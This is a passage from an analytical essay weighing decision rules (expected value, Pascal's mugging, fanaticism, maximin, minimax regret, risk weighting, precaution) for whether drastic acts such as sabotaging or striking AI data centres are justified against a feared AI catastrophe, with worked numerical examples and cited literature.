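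Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that these dangers come from the race itself. They argue that no great power would sit by while a rival gained total dominance, so agreed inspections, clear warnings and a gradual series of responses are better than a sudden panic. Their main red line is AI that carries out AI research entirely by itself. They expect the step from there to superintelligence to take months or years, which would leave time to respond.

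It would be hard to tell from abroad whether their red line had been crossed, though they are right that bad intelligence would be dangerous under any policy. Anthropic and METR disagreed about whether AI had doubled the company's pace of progress, even though METR had access to internal data. A foreign spy agency would know less, and a mistake could start a war. Inspections would help more than threats, but in the racing model, hostile teams took more risks when they knew more about a rival's abilities. Inspections therefore have to come with an agreement that limits what each side does.

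The threat may also fail to deter. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, point out that a state that stops its programme loses about as much as one whose programme is sabotaged, so it may as well continue and hope to escape sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat would still slow the programme, because protecting a project against sabotage is expensive.

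Mazarr instead proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and that each spread out and protect its own. In the example, if protection reduces an attacked state's loss from 300 to 220, a state should attack first only if it is more than 91% sure that its rival will. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also recommend making AI infrastructure more resilient.

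Protection has a drawback if states still rely on the threat of sabotage. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) notes that if projects become very resistant to hacking and covert interference, states could threaten them only with missiles. Which policy is safer depends largely on whether one state could suddenly gain a decisive lead. Mazarr thinks superintelligence will arrive through many small and uneven steps, so no single moment would justify an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja think automated research could produce a sudden leap. If they are right, a promise not to attack would matter most, and be hardest to keep, when such a leap was near.

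## Can a tiny chance of enormous stakes settle the matter?

A confident forecaster and a doubter can both argue for the drastic act, but on different grounds. The forecaster thinks the upheaval is probably coming, so contrary evidence could change the verdict. In the worked case, the measured step becomes the better choice once the forecaster's credence falls below 0.45. The doubter concedes that the forecast is almost certainly wrong but argues that the loss would be so vast that even a tiny probability of it justifies the act. An advocate who is losing a debate about probabilities can switch from the first argument to the second without noticing, because both multiply a probability by a loss.

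Suppose the threatened loss in the worked case is a trillion instead of 1,000, and nothing else changes. The drastic act then beats carrying on at any credence above 100/(0.5 × 10¹²), or 2 in 10 billion, and beats the measured step above 4.5 in 10 billion. At a credence of one in a billion, the expected losses are 1,000 for carrying on, 710 for the measured step and 600 for the drastic act, the same as for someone certain of the forecast in the original case. But someone who takes the drastic act at a credence of one in a billion is almost certain to do 100 units of harm without preventing any loss.

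### Pascal's mugging

Yudkowsky (2007), in *Pascal's Mugging*, named this problem after Blaise Pascal, who argued that the possibility of an infinite reward in heaven was reason enough to believe in God. In Yudkowsky's version, a mugger threatens to kill an astronomical but finite number of people unless he gets some money. Formal versions of Occam's razor don't guarantee that the probability of such a threat falls as fast as its size grows. They make a hypothesis less probable the longer its shortest description is, and a short description can contain an enormous number. In the notation Yudkowsky used, 3^^3 is about 7.6 trillion, while 3^^^3 is a tower of 7.6 trillion 3s, each an exponent of the one below. The extra symbol lowers the probability a little but multiplies the number of victims by far more, so the expected number of deaths rises.

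*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) presents the problem as a dialogue. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal for his wallet, which holds 10 livres, worth one happy day to Pascal. In return, the mugger promises to use magic to give him 1,000 quadrillion extra happy days. Pascal thinks there is one chance in 10 quadrillion that the mugger can and will do this, so he expects to gain 100 happy days by giving up one. He finds no flaw in the mathematics and hands over the wallet.

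This seems absurd because the mugger has offered hardly any evidence, and he chose his number after hearing how sceptical Pascal was. If Pascal had been a thousand times more sceptical, the mugger could have promised a thousand times more. Even if Pascal gave away a wallet every day, he would wait about 27 trillion years, on average, for a mugger to keep his word, so it doesn't help to argue, as people often do, that maximising expected value works well in the long run.

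Pascal loses only his own money, but in a version from *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (Kosonen, 2022), other people suffer, as they would in an air strike. Satan offers to flip a coin. Heads brings an unimaginably large paradise, and tails brings fifty years of agony for everyone on Earth, after which he returns with the same offer. The coin is so biased that it will almost certainly not land heads even in 20 million flips, which would mean a billion years of agony. If the paradise is large enough, someone who maximises expected value accepts every time.

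### The devil's trades

It is hard to say where this reasoning goes wrong. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, imagine a dying person with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that is good for ten years and works with a probability of 0.999. The trade looks excellent. He then offers 100 years with a probability of 0.999², or about 0.998, and so on, each time multiplying the years by ten and lowering the probability by 0.1%. After 50,000 trades, the ticket is good for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years, but the chance that it works is less than one in 10²¹, and the person dies that night.

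Each trade seemed to be an improvement, yet the last ticket seems far worse than the original. One response is to accept fanaticism and say that the last ticket is better. Another is to say that at least one of the trades was a mistake, which means refusing to give up a tiny amount of probability for any gain, however large. Beckstead and Thomas call this refusal timidity. The only other response is to give up transitivity, the principle that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. Without it, someone might prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and pay for a series of swaps that ends with what they started with.

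The paradox also applies to losses, which is the version relevant to drastic action. A 0.999 probability of losing 1,000 is worse than a certain loss of 100, a 0.998 probability of losing 10,000 is worse still, and so on. Anyone who agrees at every step has to accept that some tiny chance of an enormous loss is worse than losing 100 for certain.

But the argument doesn't establish how large the loss must be. If each step multiplies the loss by ten, the probability reaches 2 in 10 billion after about 22,300 steps, when the loss has more than 22,000 digits. A trillion has only 13, so someone could accept fanaticism and still deny that a trillion is enough to justify the drastic act at that probability. To show that it is enough, the doubter needs expected value theory, which makes a much stronger claim than fanaticism does.

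### The case for fanaticism

*In defense of fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2020) argues that we should accept fanaticism even if we reject expected value theory. Intuition is a poor guide to small probabilities. In one study, many people considered an operation with a 1% chance of permanent harm no worse than one with no risk. If intuition fails at 1%, we have little reason to trust our horror at acting on a chance of one in a billion.

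One of Wilkinson's arguments concerns the ancient Indus Valley, a Bronze Age civilisation about which historians know little. Suppose someone rejects fanaticism, and so thinks a one-in-a-million chance of saving a vast number of people is no better than saving one person for certain. They are also unsure how much good and bad there was in the Indus Valley, which neither choice can affect. If this uncertainty is spread widely enough, saving one person hardly changes the chance that the total good in all of history exceeds any given level, and the gamble raises that chance more at every level. The person must then say the gamble is better, on the weak principle that one should prefer an option that is at least as likely to reach every level and more likely to reach some.

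Yet this person already knows that if archaeologists told them exactly what had happened in the Indus Valley, they would stop thinking the gamble was better, whatever the answer was. Wilkinson finds it deeply irrational to hold a judgment that one is sure to abandon after learning more.

Fanatics have the same trouble, however. In the St. Petersburg game, someone flips a coin until it lands heads and wins 2 units of value if that takes one flip, 4 if it takes two, 8 if it takes three, and so on. The expected value is infinite, because each possible number of flips adds 1 to it. Suppose a fanatic has a ticket for one such game and can swap it for an equally good ticket to another. Once the first game is over, the fanatic would swap the winnings, however large, for the other ticket. Beckstead and Thomas show that every fanatical theory either leads to a version of this problem or violates an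 even more plausible principle. Kosonen also shows that two of the principles behind the Indus Valley argument imply that fanaticism is false. The Indus Valley argument therefore shows that rejecting fanaticism has drawbacks, but it doesn't show that accepting fanaticism has less serious ones.

Fanaticism is also an unreliable basis for defending a particular drastic act. Beckstead and Thomas argue that if an infinitely good outcome is possible at all, a fanatic must prefer any chance of it, however small, to any finite good. They imagine our descendants forgoing a utopia to spend nearly everything on research into infinite happiness, which is in fact impossible. For now, protecting humanity might be the best way to pursue both finite and infinite goods. But a fanatic who wants to bomb a data centre would have to drop the plan if someone described a slightly better chance of an infinite reward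 elsewhere.

### Ignoring tiny probabilities

Monton (2019), in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, proposes treating very small probabilities as zero, whatever the stakes. The mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli had suggested this in 1714. With a cut-off of one in a million, Pascal would keep his wallet in the Pascal's mugging thought experiment, and someone who gives the forecast a one-in-a-billion chance would not act on it.

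One difficulty is that the size of a probability depends on how one describes the event. A risk of 1 in 100 per century is only about 1 in 5.3 billion per minute, so someone who considered each minute separately could ignore the danger for the whole century. Likewise, if a lottery has ten million tickets and a different prize for each, the chance of winning any particular prize falls below the cut-off, but a ticket may still be worth having. *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting* (2023) argues that Bernoulli's followers need a way to tell which small probabilities to ignore, and that they can't find one without serious drawbacks.

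Beckstead and Thomas avoid the lottery problem by ignoring only the extremely good and bad ends of the range of outcomes. But any sharp probability cut-off gives strange results for probabilities close to it. An action that would create 10⁸⁰ good lives with a probability just below the cut-off would be no better than one that would create a single good life with a probability just above it.

Kosonen's most serious objection is that people who ignore small probabilities may agree to a series of trades that is certain to leave them worse off. Suppose a relief agency that ignores probabilities below one in a million is preparing for a dam failure, which has a 1% chance of happening. If the dam fails, the agency's current plan has a one in 100,000 chance of saving ten million people. The overall chance that the plan saves anyone is therefore one in ten million, so the agency ignores it and pays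 a small fee to switch to a plan that would certainly save one person if the dam failed.

If the dam fails, the original plan's chance of success is one in 100,000, which is above the cut-off, and it would save 100 people on average. The agency therefore pays again to switch back, and has paid two fees for the plan it started with. If the dam holds, the agency has paid one fee for nothing. It could avoid the second fee by deciding in advance never to switch back, but if the dam failed, it would have to stick to a plan it now thought much worse. Kosonen considers several such responses and still regards the problem as a difficult challenge.

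### A limit on value

Someone can also avoid fanaticism by holding that utility is bounded, meaning that there is a fixed limit to how good or bad any outcome can be. If no loss can count for more than a million in the worked case, the drastic act beats carrying on only at a credence above 1 in 5,000, however many lives are at stake. Risk-weighted rules give extra weight to bad outcomes but don't set such a limit.

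The drawback is that enormous differences hardly matter near the limit. In an example from Beckstead and Thomas, two options depend on the same coin flip. One gives 10¹⁰ years of happy life on heads and an hour of misery on tails. The other gives 10⁸⁰ years of happy life on heads, and an hour and one second of misery on tails. If 10¹⁰ years is close enough to the limit, the extra second of misery outweighs all the additional happy years.

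The value of helping people can also depend on events that have nothing to do with them. If enough good things happened in distant galaxies long ago, the world's total value might already be near its upper limit, and rescuing hundreds of millions of people from poverty would be almost worthless.

Kosonen adds that if the total value of everyone's well-being is bounded, the theory will recommend some options that are better for no one and worse for some people. Suppose one policy gives everyone ten extra years of life, and another gives everyone a 50% chance of 30 extra years, with one coin toss deciding for all. If expected years measure each person's interests, the gamble is better for everyone. But when total value is near its bound, a planner may value 30 extra years for everyone less than twice as much as ten, and so choose the guaranteed ten years even though that is worse for each person.

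A limit on value is also easier to accept for good things than for bad ones. Another trillion happy lives might add little to a universe already full of them, but Beckstead and Thomas doubt that further years of suffering ever become less bad. Bounded utility is therefore a more plausible reply to someone who fears losing a very good future than to someone who fears a future full of suffering.

People who are unsure whether utility has a limit may not avoid fanaticism either. Suppose someone is 99% confident that the limit is a million and 1% confident that there is none. If they average the two theories on a common scale, a loss of a trillion counts as about 10 billion. The drastic act is then better than carrying on if they think the chance of that loss is above 2 in 100 million, and a larger loss would lower that threshold. Beckstead and Thomas suggest that this may be a reason not to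 average moral theories the way one averages weather forecasts. One alternative is to follow the theory one finds most credible.

### Tiny chances that cancel

Hiller and Hasan (2023), in *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, keep expected value theory but deny that it requires Pascal to pay. The mugger has drawn attention to one remote possibility and left out the others. A second stranger might give Pascal just as many happy days for refusing, and Pascal has no reason to think this less likely than the mugger keeping his promise. The two possibilities cancel, leaving only the loss of the wallet to consider. Hiller and Hasan add that someone with unlimited powers would be unlikely to ask for 10 livres, so the request is evidence against the promise.

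The same objection can reverse the result in the worked case. With a trillion at stake and a credence of one in a billion, the drastic act's expected loss is 400 lower than that of carrying on. That advantage disappears if the act has a 4 in 10 billion chance of itself causing a loss of a trillion, for instance by starting a war. If all the tiny chances cancel, the certain harm of 100 is a decisive reason against the act.

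The chances don't cancel when there is evidence that one is larger than the other. Hiller and Hasan give the example of driving a car, which might help or harm the climate but is more likely to harm it. Similarly, a forecast backed by a plausible mechanism and tests of real machines has more support than an invented danger on the other side. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, Balfour (2021) therefore constructs a mugging from realistic claims about how everyday actions might affect humanity's long-term future. Hiller and Hasan think at least some of those effects cancel too, but concede that their answer works only for effects that do.

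The opposing possibilities also have to cancel almost exactly. With a trillion units at stake, an act that does 100 units of harm is worthwhile if, on balance, it lowers the chance of the catastrophe by more than one in 10 billion. Nobody can compare remote possibilities that precisely, and having no reason to think one likelier than the other is not a reason to think them equally likely. The cancelling objection is therefore a good answer to the mugger, but it is shaky against a forecaster who has some evidence.

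### The catastrophe and the difference one act makes

People who worry about AI often reply that this is irrelevant because their probabilities are far from tiny. According to the Effective Altruism Forum's encyclopedia entry on *Pascal's mugging*, people sometimes misuse the term for any case with high stakes, whatever the probability. The entry compares work on existential risk to voting. The reply is right about the forecast, since even the superforecasters' median of 0.4% for extinction from AI by 2100 is 20 million times as high as 2 in 10 billion.

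But the expected value of an act depends on the probability of the catastrophe multiplied by the act's chance of preventing it, and that chance can be tiny even when the catastrophe is fairly likely. Suppose someone gives the catastrophe a probability of 10% and is thinking of sabotaging one of the world's thousands of data centres. If preventing the catastrophe is worth a trillion units and the sabotage does 100 units of harm, sabotage beats carrying on as long as it has more than a one-in-a-billion chance of stopping a catastrophe that would otherwise happen. Although the forecast is reasonable, the argument for sabotage has the same form as the mugger's, because it relies on enormous stakes to outweigh a tiny chance of success.

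A tiny chance of making a difference can be a good reason to act when many such chances add up. If a seat belt has a one-in-five-million chance of saving a driver's life on each trip, it has about a 1% chance of doing so over 50,000 trips. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* accepts that wearing one is sensible, but denies that a one-in-a-million chance of a huge payoff therefore justifies a sacrifice of any size. AI safety research is more like wearing a seat belt. If 10,000 researchers each have an independent one-in-a-million chance of finding something decisive, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 1%, and their work does little harm if they all fail.

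Sabotage is less likely to add up in this way. Each attack does further harm, and it may drive projects into secrecy or turn the public against the saboteurs' cause. To break even, the lone saboteur has to lower the chance of catastrophe by one in 10 billion. It is hard to imagine evidence that could show whether a single attack lowers the chance by that much or raises it by the same amount, but the harm to the people in the building is certain.

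By contrast, a government might be able to destroy the only facility that can build the machine. If its credence is 0.1 and the strike would prevent half the loss, neither number is tiny, so Pascal's mugging is no objection to the strike. Critics would have to challenge the government's estimates or argue that it has no right to kill the people inside.

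## What do rules other than expected value advise?

Some alternatives to expected value don't use probabilities, and others give bad outcomes more weight than their probabilities alone would. In the worked case, the drastic act is easier to justify under most of these rules than under expected value, though small changes to the act often reverse this.

### The smallest worst loss

The maximin rule is to choose the option whose worst result is least bad. In the worked case, the worst losses are 1,000 for carrying on, 710 for the measured step and 600 for the drastic act, so the maximin choice is the drastic act.

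The best defence of maximin is that people sometimes have no probabilities to work with. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, asks whether the chance that AI will do horrific harm within 50 years is 10%, 20%, 40% or 60%, and doubts that anyone has a basis for answering. Treating every outcome as equally likely doesn't solve this, because the result depends on how the outcomes are divided. If the forecast is either right or wrong, each has a probability of one half, and the drastic act has a slightly lower expected loss than the measured step. If "wrong" is split into "the technology never arrives" and "it arrives and is harmless", the probability that the forecast is right falls to one third, and the measured step has the lower expected loss.

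Many economists argue that people always have probabilities, since their choices reveal them. Sunstein answers that one could also infer probabilities from the choices his two Labradors make, but that doesn't mean the dogs know the odds. He is right about that, but he also thinks complete ignorance is rare and that regulators can usually at least give a range for a risk, such as between 1% and 5%.

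Maximin is hard to defend once people have even rough probabilities, because it ignores them. It would recommend the drastic act at a credence of one in a billion, even when the stakes are too small for a fanatical expected-value argument. It would also exhaust any budget. Sunstein imagines a society facing up to a thousand possible catastrophes of unknown probability. After paying to eliminate just one, the society might have nothing left for extremely bad hazards with a 90% chance of happening.

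The result of maximin also depends on which outcomes people think to list. If the air strike could start a war that caused a further loss of 10,000, its worst loss would be 10,600, and maximin would rule it out however unlikely the war was.

### The smallest regret

Regret is the difference between an act's loss and the loss from whichever act would have been best. The minimax regret rule picks the act whose greatest possible regret is smallest.

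| Act | Regret if the forecast is right | Regret if the forecast is wrong | Greatest regret |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Carry on | 400 | 0 | 400 |
| Measured step | 110 | 10 | 110 |
| Drastic act | 0 | 100 | 100 |

Minimax regret narrowly favors the drastic act at a cost of 100, but favors the measured step once that cost exceeds 105. At a cost of 120, for example, the drastic act's greatest regret is 120 and the measured step's is 90. Maximin would still recommend the drastic act until its cost reached 210.

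Minimax regret counts needless harm as well as missed protection, so it can't justify an enormous sacrifice for a slightly better worst case. Its main weakness is that an option nobody should take can change the ranking of the others. Suppose people could also speed the technology up, losing 1,100 if the forecast is right and gaining 50 if it is wrong. The rule ranks this option last, with a greatest regret of 500. But adding it raises the drastic act's greatest regret to 150, and the measured step becomes the best choice.

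### Extra weight on bad outcomes

*Weighing the Risks of Climate Change* (Buchak, 2019) describes a rule that still uses probabilities but lets people give worse outcomes more weight. In one example, a student has a 99% chance of succeeding as a lawyer, which is worth 1, and a 10% chance of succeeding as a musician, which is worth 10. Failure is worth 0. Expected value favours music school, by 1 to 0.99. A cautious student might instead square the probability of the better outcome and give the rest of the weight to the worse one. Law school is then worth about 0.98 and music school 0.1.

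The theory's best defence is that a person has only one life. Someone who takes the same gamble hundreds of times will end up close to the average, so their attitude to risk hardly matters. Someone choosing a career, or facing an upheaval that happens once, can't count on that. Buchak thinks people may reasonably differ in how far they protect themselves against bad outcomes and how far they pursue very good ones. She considers maximin unreasonable because it gives no weight to good outcomes.

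Every act in the worked case turns out better if the forecast is wrong. At a credence of 0.3 in the forecast, the better outcome has a probability of 0.7. Squaring that gives it a weight of 0.49, and the worse outcome gets the remaining 0.51. The risk-weighted losses are 510 for carrying on, 367 for the measured step and 355 for the drastic act. The drastic act now beats the measured step at any credence above about 0.26, down from 0.45.

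Risk aversion favours the drastic act here because the act works like insurance. It adds 100 to the loss if the forecast is wrong and takes 400 off the loss if it is right, so it narrows the gap between the two outcomes from 1,000 to 500. (This is a separate matter from the curvature of utility in the economic models, because the units in the worked case already measure how bad each outcome is.)

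Risk aversion counts against a drastic act when the act itself is the gamble. In Bostrom's comparison between launching a superintelligence now and never launching one, maximizing expected value justified a launch with a risk of extinction of up to 97%. If risk aversion is modeled by squaring the chance of success, and the 40 years of life without a launch are treated as certain, the limit falls to 83%. If the superintelligence would add only 20 years to the average life, the same adjustment lowers the limit from 33% to 18%.

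An air strike can be both insurance and a gamble. In the earlier example, the strike has a 1% chance of starting a war that adds a loss of 10,000. Someone who is certain of the forecast and follows expected value would still slightly prefer the strike, which has an expected loss of 700 against 710 for the measured step. A risk-averse rule that squares the 99% chance of avoiding war gives the war a weight of about 2%, which raises the strike's loss to 799. Someone this averse to risk would prefer the measured step however confident they were in the forecast.

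No evidence can settle how much extra weight worse outcomes should get, which is the most serious difficulty for public decisions. Buchak sees little hope that people will agree on a single attitude to risk, but she suggests a rough limit of giving the worse half of the possible outcomes about five times the weight of the better half. Even that would lower the threshold in the worked case only to about 0.21, so reasonable risk aversion can't justify the drastic act when the forecast is improbable.

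### Risk aversion and human extinction

In *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, Pettigrew (2022) applies Buchak's theory to donors who want to do the most good over the whole future. In his model, humanity has a 1% chance of dying out within a century, a 1 in 100,000 chance of a happy future lasting a billion years, and a 1 in 10 million chance of an equally long future of misery. Otherwise, the future is middling. The happy future is as good as the miserable one is bad.

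Preventing extinction raises the probability of both long futures by the same proportion. Expected value recommends it because the happy future is a hundred times as likely as the miserable one. If a donor is moderately averse to risk, and raises the probability of doing at least so well to the power of 1.5 instead of squaring it, the weight on the happy future drops to about 1 in 32 million and the weight on the miserable future rises to about 1 in 7 million. Misery then counts nearly five times as much as happiness, so the donor should prefer a charity that works for a peaceful end to humanity. With these figures, any power above 1.4 gives the same result.

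The squared weights in the worked case are well above that level. The same attitude therefore makes people more inclined to take drastic action against a catastrophe in one model and to welcome extinction in the other. The worked case assumes that nothing is worse than the threatened loss. If survival might lead to something worse than extinction, preventing extinction is no longer the cautious choice.

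Pettigrew says he does not know what to conclude, and he isn't asking anyone to redirect their donations. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, reply that people who fear a miserable future should work against its causes, such as permanent totalitarianism. If both options reduce the chance of misery equally, making a good or middling future more likely is better than making extinction more likely, whatever one's attitude to risk. They also doubt that extinction could happen peacefully, and think that trying to cause it could make a miserable future more likely. The first reply is enough to defeat the recommendation to hasten extinction, unless doing so is much easier than reducing the causes of misery.

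Pettigrew also argues that people who aren't averse to risk should follow the same advice, because their choice affects others who are. Buchak had proposed that anyone choosing for a stranger should assume the most risk-averse attitude that is reasonable. For example, a carpool driver needs the passengers' permission to drive with broken seat belts, but not to arrive late after fixing them. In Pettigrew's example, the leader of a climbing group is roped to seven others and must decide without consulting them whether to continue up a dangerous slope. Three of the group would rather turn back, and Pettigrew thinks the leader should descend even though most would go on.

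Kowalczyk and Venkatesh think a simpler principle explains the climbing case, namely that one shouldn't expose people to serious harm without their consent. They also point out that a policy may change who is born. If parents would have bold children in a city and timid ones in a suburb, they can't consult their children's attitude to risk before deciding where to live. The consent principle counts against drastic acts such as an air strike, which endangers people who never agreed to it, even when the strike would reduce the overall risk.

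### A range of probabilities

People whose evidence doesn't support a single probability can use a range instead, called an imprecise credence. For example, someone might be able to say only that their credence in the forecast should be between 0.2 and 0.6.

| Act | Expected loss at 0.2 | Expected loss at 0.6 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Carry on | 200 | 600 |
| Measured step | 150 | 430 |
| Drastic act | 200 | 400 |

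The measured step is better than carrying on at every point in the range, so the uncertainty doesn't affect that choice. Sunstein recommends the same kind of check for regulations. A rule that costs $100 million is worth having if its benefits are somewhere between $150 million and $5 billion, even if nobody can say where. But expected value gives no single answer between the measured step and the drastic act, because the measured step is better below 0.45 and worse above it.

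One rule is to assume the least favourable credence for each act. Every act here looks worst at 0.6, where the drastic act has the lowest expected loss. But this rule ignores the rest of the range, so someone whose range ran from 0.001 to 0.6 would get the same advice, although most of the added possibilities count against the drastic act.

Applying minimax regret to the range gives the opposite answer. The drastic act's greatest regret is 50, at a credence of 0.2, and the measured step's is 30, at 0.6. Dominitz and Manski (2026), in *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space*, describe a doctor who must choose between aggressive treatment and surveillance, knowing only a range for the probability that the patient is ill. Under minimax regret, the doctor treats aggressively if the middle of the range is above the threshold for treatment. In the present case the middle is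 0.4 and the threshold is 0.45, so the measured step is best. If the range ran up to 0.8, the middle would be 0.5 and the drastic act would be best.

A more permissive rule allows any act that is best at some credence in the range, so it permits either the measured step or the drastic act but rules out carrying on. It assumes no more precision than the evidence supports, but it doesn't help a government choose between the two acts. Under a more conservative rule, a government should leave its present plan only for one that is better at every credence in the range. A government that is carrying on should then move to the measured step and stay there, but one already committed to the drastic act could keep to it. This rule gives too much weight to where the government happened to start.

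*Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* distinguishes pessimism about probabilities from the risk aversion in Buchak's theory. Better evidence would narrow the range of probabilities and so weaken the case for caution based on pessimism. It would not weaken the case based on risk aversion, because someone who knew the exact odds could still give extra weight to bad outcomes.

### Cluelessness

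The effects of an act can be harder to estimate than the danger. In *Cluelessness*, the philosopher Greaves distinguishes simple cases from complex ones. In a simple case, an act might have huge unforeseen effects, but people have no more reason to expect good ones than bad ones, and Greaves thinks they may treat the two as equally likely. In a complex case, people have real reasons on both sides and can't tell how to weigh them. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019) rejects this distinction and concludes that the problem is worse than Greaves believes.

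There is evidence both that bombing a data centre would stop a dangerous project and that it would provoke secret ones. Suppose the credence in the forecast is 0.6, but the drastic act's effectiveness could be anything from −0.2 to 0.5, where a negative figure means the act increases the loss. Its expected loss is then between 400 and 820, compared with 430 for the measured step. Assuming the least favourable figure and minimising the maximum regret both favour the measured step.

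But a pause could also backfire. If the measured step's effectiveness ranged from −0.1 to 0.3, its expected loss would be between 430 and 670. Both rules would then recommend carrying on, with its expected loss of 600. This result assumes that the consequences of carrying on are known. If people are equally unsure what an unrestrained race would lead to, carrying on loses its advantage. Cluelessness is therefore a better argument against confidently recommending any act than for doing nothing, and it counts most against acts that can't be corrected once their effects become clear.

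### The precautionary principle

Governments often express caution through the precautionary principle. The 1992 Rio Declaration says that where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental harm. Buchak calls statements like this the weaker version of the principle. The stronger version says that people must take precautions against any serious harm they can't rule out.

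Sunstein's best-known objection is to the stronger version of the precautionary principle. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) quotes him as writing that the principle threatens to paralyse people by "forbidding regulation, inaction, and every step in between". In the worked case, nobody can rule out that carrying on will allow a catastrophe, that an air strike will start a war, or that even a short delay will lead to deaths that a cure would have prevented. The principle therefore forbids all three acts and gives no advice. In practice, people apply it only to the danger they already have in mind.

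The philosopher Stephen Gardiner tried to avoid this in *A core precautionary principle* (2006) by limiting when the principle applies. He borrowed three conditions from John Rawls, who had used the maximin rule in his theory of justice. The conditions are that

- people have no reliable probabilities,
- they care little about what they could gain beyond what the cautious option guarantees, and
- the other options could have outcomes that they can hardly accept.

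Gardiner added that the threat must be realistic. In his example, one option pays $100 or gets you shot, and the other pays $50 or gets you a slap on the wrist. Most people who didn't know the probabilities would take the second.

Sunstein finds these conditions sensible but close to trivial, since anyone would remove a possible catastrophe if it meant giving up almost nothing. Real precautions are expensive, and eliminating the worst that AI could do would also mean giving up large gains in health and income. He suggests weighing how much worse one option's worst case is than the other's against how much people lose by avoiding it. In the worked case, choosing the drastic act over the measured step improves the worst case by 110 but adds 90 to the loss if the forecast is wrong, so the argument for maximin is weak. He still thinks strong protective measures are reasonable against a real catastrophe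 of unknown probability if waiting to learn more would be imprudent.

Gardiner's second condition all but rules out drastic acts, because people can't say that they care little about a war or about those killed in a strike. The measured step, with its cost of 10, comes much closer to meeting it, so Gardiner's principle supports that step over carrying on. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) objects that precaution consists of many different practices, which no single rule can capture. That may be true, but a decision-maker still needs to know when a precaution sacrifices too much, and applying Gardiner's conditions at least makes them ask.

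The philosopher Martin Peterson showed that some precise versions of the precautionary principle are also logically inconsistent with widely accepted criteria for rational choice, and *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* extends his results to cases without usable probabilities. Buchak argues that strong risk aversion gives much of the same advice without this inconsistency, and it takes the downsides of precautions into account.

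### A legal duty to regulate AI

Druzin and colleagues, law professors in Hong Kong, argue that states already have a legal duty to regulate AI because of the danger of extinction, even though scientists disagree about whether the threat exists. They contend that precaution has become a general principle of international law and applies to dangerous technologies as well as to the environment. In their view, the duty follows from this principle together with states' obligation under human rights law to protect life.

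The first step is the most doubtful. As Druzin and colleagues acknowledge, a World Trade Organization panel found in 2006 that no international court had authoritatively recognised precaution as a general principle. A tribunal on the law of the sea said in 2011 only that there was a trend in that direction, and at least one scholar thinks the principle still applies only to the environment. Even if the argument succeeds, it establishes only a duty to regulate. The Rio wording covers only cost-effective measures, so using it to justify an air strike would still require the comparison of costs and benefits that the principle was supposed to make unnecessary.

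### Outcomes nobody has listed

All of these rules start from a list of possible outcomes, and the worst surprises may be missing from it. Dominitz and Manski therefore add a catch-all outcome meaning "none of the above". They give each outcome a degree of membership from 0 to 1 to express how far it belongs on the list. These degrees aren't probabilities and needn't add up to 1. The decision-maker multiplies each regret by the outcome's degree of membership. The consequences of the catch-all are unknown, so the decision-maker sets limits on how much better or worse one act could be than another in that outcome.

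If both listed outcomes in the worked case have a degree of 1, minimax regret narrowly favours the air strike. Suppose an unlisted outcome could make the strike up to 500 worse than either alternative, but never better. If that outcome has a degree of 0.3, the strike's greatest weighted regret rises from 100 to 150, so the measured step, at 110, becomes the best choice. The choice switches at a degree of 0.22.

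On this account, the precautionary principle is a claim about which option has the worse surprises. That is an improvement because people can argue about such a claim. Dominitz and Manski suggest that in climate policy, rapid emissions cuts may be the safe option and gradual cuts the one open to bad surprises. Someone who wants to halt AI can similarly argue that an unprecedented technology has more unknown dangers than a ban does. That argument is much harder to make for an air strike, because wars also bring many surprises. The method's weakness is that nothing determines whether the degree should be 0.2 or 0.3, and Dominitz and Manski have yet to find out whether real decision-makers can use it.

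### Where the rules agree

The table applies the main rules to the original case and to three less favourable versions of the drastic act. Rules that take a single credence use 0.4, and those that take a range use 0.2 to 0.6.

| Rule | Original case | Act costs 120 | Act prevents 40% of the loss | Act has a 1% chance of adding a loss of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest expected loss | Measured | Measured | Measured | Measured |
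| Lowest risk-weighted loss | Drastic | Drastic | Measured | Measured |
| Smallest worst loss | Drastic | Drastic | Drastic | Measured |
| Smallest regret | Drastic | Measured | Measured | Measured |
| Least favourable credence in the range | Drastic | Drastic | Measured | Measured |
| Smallest regret over the range | Measured | Measured | Measured | Measured |

No rule recommends carrying on in any of these versions, so the case for the measured step holds even for someone who rejects expected value, as long as the step is unlikely to backfire. All the rules also reject an act that leaves people worse off whether or not the forecast is right, such as the drastic act with an effectiveness of 0.05.

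The decision rule affects the choice between a measured step and a drastic act only when the drastic act's harm is modest and well understood. Someone who defends an air strike with worst-case reasoning, to avoid arguing about probabilities, has to claim that the strike could not lead to anything worse than the outcome it is meant to prevent.

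## May an emergency override moral and legal rules?

The decision rules compared so far all rank acts by the losses that might follow. None takes account of who suffers a loss, or whether anyone had the right to impose it. In the worked case, the drastic act's 100 units of harm would count the same whether they came from a tax or from the deaths of the night shift at a data centre. But most people think it can be wrong to kill someone who threatens nobody, even if fewer people die as a result.

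### Three views of moral rules

Consequentialists think the right act is the one with the best results, so they treat a rule against killing as a summary of what usually works out best. Critics often reply with the example of a surgeon who could save five dying patients by killing a healthy visitor for his organs. A consequentialist can answer that people would avoid hospitals that allowed this. But that is only a reason to keep the killing secret, and it isn't why most people object to it.

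Absolutists think that some acts, such as intentionally killing an innocent person, are wrong whatever the stakes. Threshold deontologists also believe that an act can be wrong regardless of its results, but they allow exceptions when enough is at stake. They would forbid killing one person to save five, but might allow it to save a million.

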